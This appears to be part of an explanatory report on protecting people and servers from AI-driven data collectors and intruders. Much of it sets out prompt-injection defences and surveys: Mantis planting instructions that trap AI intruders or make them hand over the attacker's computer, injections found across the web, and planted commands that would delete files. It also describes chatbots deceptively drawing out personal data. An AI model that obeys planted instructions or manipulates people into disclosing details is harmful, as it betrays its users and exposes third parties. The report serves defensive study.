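A company can use planted text to protect a server, including one that holds personal records. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a system that defends against intruders controlled by a language model. Such an intruder reads the target's response to each command before choosing the next one, so the responses can influence what it does. Mantis offers decoys that look easy to break into and sends its planted instructions only after the intruder has broken into one.

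The instructions can have either of two aims. The milder is to keep the intruder searching through endless fake folders, which wastes the attacker's time and money. The more aggressive is to make the intruder give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

The researchers tested Mantis against three publicly available attack programs that ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three machines from Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into computers. An attack succeeded if the program retrieved a secret text within 30 rounds. All three machines were rated very easy to break into, which made the test harder for Mantis because an intruder could quickly get in through the real weakness.

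The programs succeeded in 134 of 150 attacks without Mantis and in 11 of 450 with it. Mantis worked as intended about 95% of the time. It failed mainly when a program could not break into the decoy and moved on to the real service, because the program never received the planted instructions.

These attackers did not know about Mantis. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who did could tell their programs to avoid its decoys or filter out its usual phrases. They argue that attackers might then need a person to supervise each program, which would make large-scale attacks more expensive. This benefit is more realistic, though smaller than one would expect from the 95%. The tests also used models from 2024, and attackers now have much better ones.

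Other researchers have continued this work. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, use several weaknesses of language models, including their biases and limited memory, to hide valuable systems from automated intruders, expose the intruders with bait or trap them in loops. (Mirsky also worked on the romance-baiting study.)

### What websites already plant

Some websites contain instructions for language models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had saved in October 2025. They looked for almost 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million, from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). A targeted search of two directories of internet-connected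 computers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The true number must be higher, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and instructions inside images.

The researchers labelled 4,093 of these injections as attempts to protect data, about half concerning personal information and half copyright. They labelled 3,096 as attempts to identify AI bots, for instance by telling any AI that writes a job application to include a particular phrase. Some injections had more than one label, so at most 47% of the total were defensive.

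Defensive injections are not always easy to tell from offensive ones, though. The researchers classed 8,894 injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems and counted them as offensive. Nearly all of these are meant to make a model produce nonsense, which a website owner might also do to keep collectors away. The true number of defensive injections could therefore be considerably higher.

Website operators had placed 81% of the injections found in the web archive. Another 18% were in material that others had contributed, such as job advertisements, and about 2% were in users' comments. More than half of the operators' injections were in headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. People whose profiles are on someone else's platform usually can't change the headers, so this method is mostly available to those who run their own site.

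Many website owners also seem to have copied the text from one another, since one formula appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Injections tend to stay in place. About two-thirds of the pages the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already had one then.

Google's security researchers also scanned Common Crawl. According to SecurityWeek, they found attempts to deter AI agents, along with pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Google reports that many of the matches in its early experiments were research papers and articles about prompt injection, so a count based on phrases alone would be far too high. Google left social media for a later study, and Common Crawl covers such sites poorly, so neither scan shows how often people plant instructions in their social media profiles.

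### How newer models respond

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They gave each model the affected pages in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of trials with plain text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the other commercial model whose size is not public together followed it in 5 of 800 trials.

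Plain text produced the highest success rate in the test, probably because removing a page's code also removes the signs that some of its text was hidden. But converting a page to plain text also removes its headers and comments, so the models may never have received some of the 100 instructions in that format. The success rate for the instructions they did receive could be higher than the reported rate.

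These results look much worse for defenders than those of Liu and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues wrote their text to answer exactly what the collector would ask, while many of the injections on the web are crude orders to print random numbers or tell a story. The later study also included injections meant as attacks, and it asked for summaries instead of personal details. It is good evidence that the injections now on the web rarely work, but weaker evidence about how a carefully written one would affect a current model.

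Khodayari and colleagues warn that even a low success rate can matter when many AI systems read the same text. An attacker can gain from a few successes among thousands of attempts. But a low success rate gives little protection to someone hiding a phone number, because a text that misleads 2% of collectors leaves the number exposed to the other 98%.

Planted text may never stop working completely. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), that developers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. But a defender can't choose which model a collector uses, and a collector who notices false results can switch to a model that resists planted text better.

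### Honest readers

Planted text can also mislead tools that people use for good reasons. If a conference organiser asks an AI assistant for a speaker's address, the assistant may return the false one. An AI search service might repeat it to many more people. A made-up phone number may also belong to a real person.

Liu and colleagues point out that screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may read the hidden text too. A blind visitor could then hear that the real contact details are false, followed by invented ones. They leave this problem to future work. It is a serious drawback for a public page, because it affects legitimate visitors who may have no other way to read the page.

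Khodayari and colleagues found 157 injections that contained commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an AI system ran them. A site owner might intend such a command for a hostile data collector, but an ordinary user's assistant could run it instead.

Mantis avoids most of these problems because it sends instructions only to an intruder that has already broken into a decoy, which an honest visitor has no reason to do. Security testers sometimes break into decoys, so a company that hires them would have to tell them about Mantis or switch it off.

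A visible notice would be fairer to honest readers than hidden false information. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) presents a test of texts that websites could use to stop malicious AI agents, including agents that collect personal information. One is an ordinary legal notice stating that the site is for human visitors only. It contains no hidden commands and relies on the model's safety training to make the agent comply. An agent running on a model without such training would be less likely to stop.

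### Acting against an intruder's machine

The legal risk is greatest when a defender takes control of the attacker's computer. The notice in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* cites laws against computer misuse in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Such laws generally prohibit accessing a computer without permission, and being attacked doesn't obviously give a defender permission to break into the attacker's machine. That machine may also belong to an innocent third party, because attackers often work through hijacked computers.

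Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that hacking back raises legal and ethical difficulties, and they experimented only on isolated machines and machines set up for security training. They have still released Mantis for anyone to use. The Stack, a technology news site, advised readers to consult a lawyer before deploying it.

Trapping an intruder in fake folders is probably legally safer, because everything the defender controls stays on the defender's own server. Putting false details on a personal page doesn't involve access to anyone else's computer either, but it could cause trouble if an employer or public authority relied on them.

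## Protections that do not depend on fooling the chatbot

Other protections do not depend on redirecting the model. Companies can inspect chatbots before the public uses them, software can warn users about a message before they send it, and users can decide in advance what they will never type. The law mostly applies after a chatbot has collected the information, and it can be enforced only against operators who can be found.

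### Inspecting chatbots before people use them

A company that hosts other people's chatbots can check what they collect and remove those that break its rules. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined 119,274 custom GPTs, the chatbots that outsiders build on ChatGPT. About 4.6% had an Action, which connects the chatbot to a service outside OpenAI and can send that service what users type.

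Developers have to describe the data their Actions take in. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these descriptions into 145 types of data, and people who checked about 2,000 of the results found 92% correct. About half of the Actions collected at least five types, and a fifth collected ten or more.

Some GPTs collected data that OpenAI forbids them to collect. Wu and colleagues write that 9.1% of GPTs had an Action that took security credentials, but their detailed figures show that this is 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions, or about 0.4% of all those they examined. Most of these credentials were keys that one program uses to identify itself to another. Only 0.7% of the GPTs with Actions, or roughly 40, collected passwords. One of them, a task manager, asked the researchers for a user name and password, supposedly for a sign-in method that doesn't normally need them.

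Privacy policies were little help. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. In one recipe assistant, the Action that found recipes received only the user's ingredients and preferences, but a second Action, for advertising, received the whole message, including details about the user's health.

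Disclosure was still poor in January 2026, when Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood found 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's store (*Do No Harm?*, 2026). Of the 170 with Actions, only 73 (43%) had a privacy policy that the researchers could open. Wu and colleagues had downloaded policies for 94% of Actions, but some of those were empty pages, and the samples differ too much to show that disclosure has got worse. User ratings are not much help either, since 91% of the medical GPTs had none. One author had published 690 of the medical GPTs, and users cannot judge that author's identity or expertise from the store.

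Wu and colleagues studied what developers declared, not what the chatbots did. The data type developers declared most often was the search query, which can contain anything the user has said, so even an accurate declaration may reveal little about what an operator receives. Testing the chatbots themselves could catch more. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether custom GPTs comply with the store's policies. (Two of the researchers also worked on the King's College trial.) According to Ogundoyin and colleagues, however, this method relies on single messages, and a malicious chatbot may not ask for anything personal until later in a conversation.

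Companies can also limit what a model sends to outside services. This mainly helps when the operator is honest and the danger comes from elsewhere, such as a web page with hidden instructions. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect language models to outside tools through a common standard, and found that only 37.2% required approval before the model could use a tool. An approval step does not restrain a malicious operator, who already receives every message and can leave the step out. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports that 12.4% of 10,655 programs that provide such tools risked leaking private information.

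Operators can avoid store audits by running a downloaded model on their own website. But they would lose the store's audience and the trust people place in a well-known platform, so audits still make it harder for them to reach people.

### Warnings before a message goes out

Software on the user's device can check a message and warn the user before a chatbot receives it, no matter who runs the chatbot. The University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a project to develop such warnings and calls it preliminary. One researcher is at Buffalo, and the others are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese technology company Tencent.

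Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled about 250,000 messages for *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models* and used GPT-4o to label them. The labels show whether each message revealed anything private about the user, which words revealed it, and what they revealed. They cover plans, opinions and preferences as well as names and addresses. In a check of 400 samples, GPT-4o's labels for whether anything private was present matched human judgements 96% of the time.

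The researchers then trained small models to do the same job. The table shows the results for the best of these, which has 7 billion parameters, and for Presidio, the Microsoft tool whose results agreed poorly with a human coder's in the King's College trial.

| Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model: messages it classified correctly as private or not | 84% | 88% |
| Trained model: private phrases it found | 71% | 80% |
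| Trained model: flagged phrases that were private | 60% | 69% |
| Presidio: private phrases it found | 14% | 19% |
| Presidio: flagged phrases that were private | 25% | 23% |

Presidio did badly because it looks for standard identifiers such as names and phone numbers, which make up little of what people reveal in these conversations. But the trained model also missed about three in ten private phrases in English, and four in ten of the phrases it flagged were false alarms. Its explanations scored at most 44.7 out of 100, although the score depends on shared wording and may be too low for correct explanations that use different words. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is not good enough for practical use. Even a perfect detector might annoy people, because it would flag about a third of the English messages under this broad definition of private information.

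In the university's account, Shaojie Tang, one of the researchers, says that small trained models can detect privacy risks more effectively than much larger cloud-based systems. The larger model in that comparison had 72 billion parameters but had not been trained for this task. The tests also treated GPT-4o's labels as the right answers, so they can't show that the small models outperform GPT-4o. The Chinese messages came from conversations between people, not with chatbots.

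Zeng and colleagues tested how well software detects private information, but not whether people act on its warnings. Nezhad and colleagues studied this with their ten computer science students, who used an imitation of ChatGPT. In the second session, the warning panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing names, phone numbers, e-mail or postal addresses, birth dates or social security numbers. The student could remove each detail, replace it with a false one or, for postal addresses and birth dates, make it less exact. The researchers excluded health and financial details from the warnings to see whether students would protect these without help.

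In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, three hid everything the panel flagged, five hid some of it, one sent it all unchanged, and one barely used the chatbot. Four also began deleting sensitive details before they pressed "send". But only one searched for details that the panel didn't cover. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or said there might be more, but did nothing about them.

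The warnings probably made a difference, but ten students are too few to show how large it would be for other people. All ten had also done similar tasks in the first session, so practice may explain part of the change. The unprotected bank details are more worrying. The panel caught every detail of the kinds it covered because the researchers had prepared the documents. A real detector would miss some, and people who rely on it might assume that anything unflagged is safe.

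A malicious chatbot makes it harder for users to decide what to share. Most of the students based that decision partly on whether the task needed the detail, and a malicious chatbot can make its questions seem relevant, as the reciprocal chatbots did in the King's College trial. Software that checks only the user's message can't detect whether the chatbot had a good reason to ask. The warnings that Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua recommend would take the chatbot's request into account, but if the warning tool works only in a web browser, the chatbot's operator could avoid it by moving the conversation to another app.

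### Harmless facts that identify someone together

A list of forbidden details, such as names and card numbers, checks each item separately. But facts that are each true of thousands of people may together fit only one. Researchers measure this risk with k-anonymity, where k is the number of people who match everything a text reveals. For three facts a, b and c,

k = N × P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b)

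Here N is the size of the population, P(a) is the share of people for whom the first fact is true, P(b | a) is the share of those people for whom the second is also true, and so on. In an invented example, a city of a million people has 10,000 nurses, of whom 200 are pregnant, and five of those work nights at the children's hospital. A message that mentions these facts fits only five people, even without a name or number, and a colleague could probably tell which of them wrote it.

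*Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) compared ordinary filters with a large language model that reasoned step by step from written privacy rules. The filters removed fewer than 5% of the risks to trade secrets in the test messages, while the model removed 90%. It did this by making descriptions more general, for example by replacing a project's code name with "a strategic internal initiative". The aim was for every message to fit at least five real people or organisations.

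This method is not yet practical on an ordinary laptop. The researchers used a powerful model in place of one that would run locally, and concluded that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters can't yet reason well enough. They also found a problem that a better model would not solve. A technical question may depend on an exact error code that also identifies the company's product, so hiding the code to protect the company makes a useful answer impossible.

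Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) tried much smaller models in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*. A model on the user's device rewrites each question, sends the new version to a stronger remote model and adapts the answer. To improve the small models' instructions, the researchers used 166 real questions in which people had revealed something about themselves, sometimes without any direct identifier. They then tested the models on other questions.

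The results were mixed. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of direct identifiers that reached the remote model fell from 29% to 11%, and the answers improved. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share rose from 25% to 36%, and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 35% to 67%. The procedure rewarded good answers and a high estimated k but not the removal of direct identifiers, which may explain the increases. The estimates of k came from a language model's general knowledge, and the researchers have not checked them against real population figures.

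Models can infer personal details from real people's writing as well as from simulated conversations about mental health. Staab and colleagues had language models guess personal details about Reddit users from their comments. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the test covered 520 profiles and eight details, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Models worked about 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost. Running the comments through anonymisation software first did not stop the models from inferring these details.

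According to the survey, people can make these inferences too, so the main change is that making them is now quick and cheap. People labelled the profiles by hand, which probably favoured facts a careful reader could find. A model would do worse with facts that leave no trace in what someone writes.

Partial answers are therefore riskier than they seem. One student in the study by Nezhad and colleagues thought a single type of detail wasn't enough to reveal much about a person, and another thought a document was safe without the name. They may be right about a single message, but an operator who keeps every message can combine the details.

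### Rules that users can set for themselves

On 9 November 2026, New York's consumer protection division advised people to keep private information out of chatbots, including names, addresses, birth dates, social security and bank account numbers, diagnoses, test results, legal documents and passwords (*New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots*, 2026). The advice mainly concerns honest companies, which may keep conversations, use them for training or lose them in a data breach. Following it would also protect people from a malicious operator, even if they didn't recognise the operator as malicious.

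Few people could follow the whole list, though. Anyone who wants a chatbot to explain a diagnosis has to mention it, and 49% of American adults were using chatbots by February 2026. If advice rules out common uses, people may ignore the rest of it. A short absolute rule, like the one that protected a work password in the Tsinghua study, is easier to follow. It should cover things a chatbot almost never needs, such as passwords, PINs, card details and identity numbers. For everything else, users can share only what the question requires and be less exact where that does no harm, such as by giving an age range. False answers can also help, but people tend to give them only once they are suspicious.

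Users can also check who is asking. Someone who gets a request from a supposed bank or employer can verify it by calling a number from a bank card or an old letter. This works however convincing the chatbot is, because its operator doesn't control that number. With an unfamiliar chatbot, users can look for a named company behind it. If they can't find one, it is safest to assume that a stranger will read everything they type.

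New online friends are harder to check. The user may have no independent number to call, and a video call proves little because scam compounds sometimes put a worker on camera. A relative or friend outside the relationship may notice what the user has missed, which is especially useful before the user sends any money or documents.

All this advice puts the burden on the user. Grötzner and Tippe call that unsustainable, because removing sensitive details by hand is tedious and error-prone, and people often neglect it when they are tired. The Tsinghua study supports their view, since its participants disclosed a good deal despite a general warning beforehand. Zhang and colleagues want users to learn to recognise specific manipulative tactics, but they did not test whether such training works. People who are ill, frightened or lonely may also find it hardest to stay on guard. Companies and governments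 should therefore do more to protect users, but in the meantime users can follow a few simple rules with little effort.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids most of what a malicious chatbot does. Anyone who collects personal data must have a legal basis for it, tell people who is collecting it and why, and take no more than that purpose requires. Information about health, religion and some other subjects has extra protection. An operator who hides the purpose can't use a user's willingness to answer as an excuse, because consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

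Platforms may not make these rights easy to use. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI required custom GPTs to obey privacy laws, but they found no controls that let users opt out of the use or sale of their data.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that wins someone's trust to take their savings would probably fall under the ban. One that draws out a person's age and hobbies might not, because significant harm may be hard to show. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

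Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act, a provider can be a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and offers it under its own name. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay either of these rules.

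Several American states have narrower laws. Since 2019 California has prohibited people from passing off a bot as human to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that only collects personal information may fall outside this law. Since January 2026 the state has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York requires such a notice at the start of a conversation with an AI companion and at least every three hours after that. In Utah, a business that uses a chatbot to deal with consumers must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if someone clearly asks.

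Most of these state rules would not have changed anything for participants in the King's College trial, who knew they were talking to a chatbot but not what its operator wanted. A Utah law on mental-health chatbots is more relevant because it generally forbids companies from selling or sharing what users type. Federal law against deceptive business practices can also apply when a company lies about what it does with people's answers. Zhang and colleagues call on regulators to define where harmless persuasion ends and coercion begins, which is difficult when the chatbot only asks friendly questions.

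### Operators who are anonymous or abroad

Both European laws can apply to foreign operators who offer a chatbot to people in the EU. Regulators can enforce them against an identifiable company with a business to protect. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data. An anonymous operator with a rented server is much harder to fine. Users also can't demand that such an operator delete their data, because they don't know whom to ask.

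Other companies can act on evidence of what a chatbot does, without knowing the operator's name. A store can remove the chatbot, a provider or messaging service can close accounts, and a web host can take down a site. Companies can also share evidence, as WhatsApp did before OpenAI banned the network around Poipet. Moderation filters are unlikely to flag a conversation while it is still friendly, so companies depend partly on reports from users. An operator who uses a downloaded model has no provider account to lose but still needs a way to reach people and, in a fraud, a way to receive money. A bank may therefore be able to stop a payment after every earlier protection has failed, although it can't get the victim's personal information back.

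Criminal investigators sometimes identify the organisers. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged the head of a Cambodian business group with running scam compounds that used forced labour, and sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Investigations on this scale are rare and follow large sums of money, so they are unlikely to help someone who told an unknown operator about an illness or a job but lost no money.
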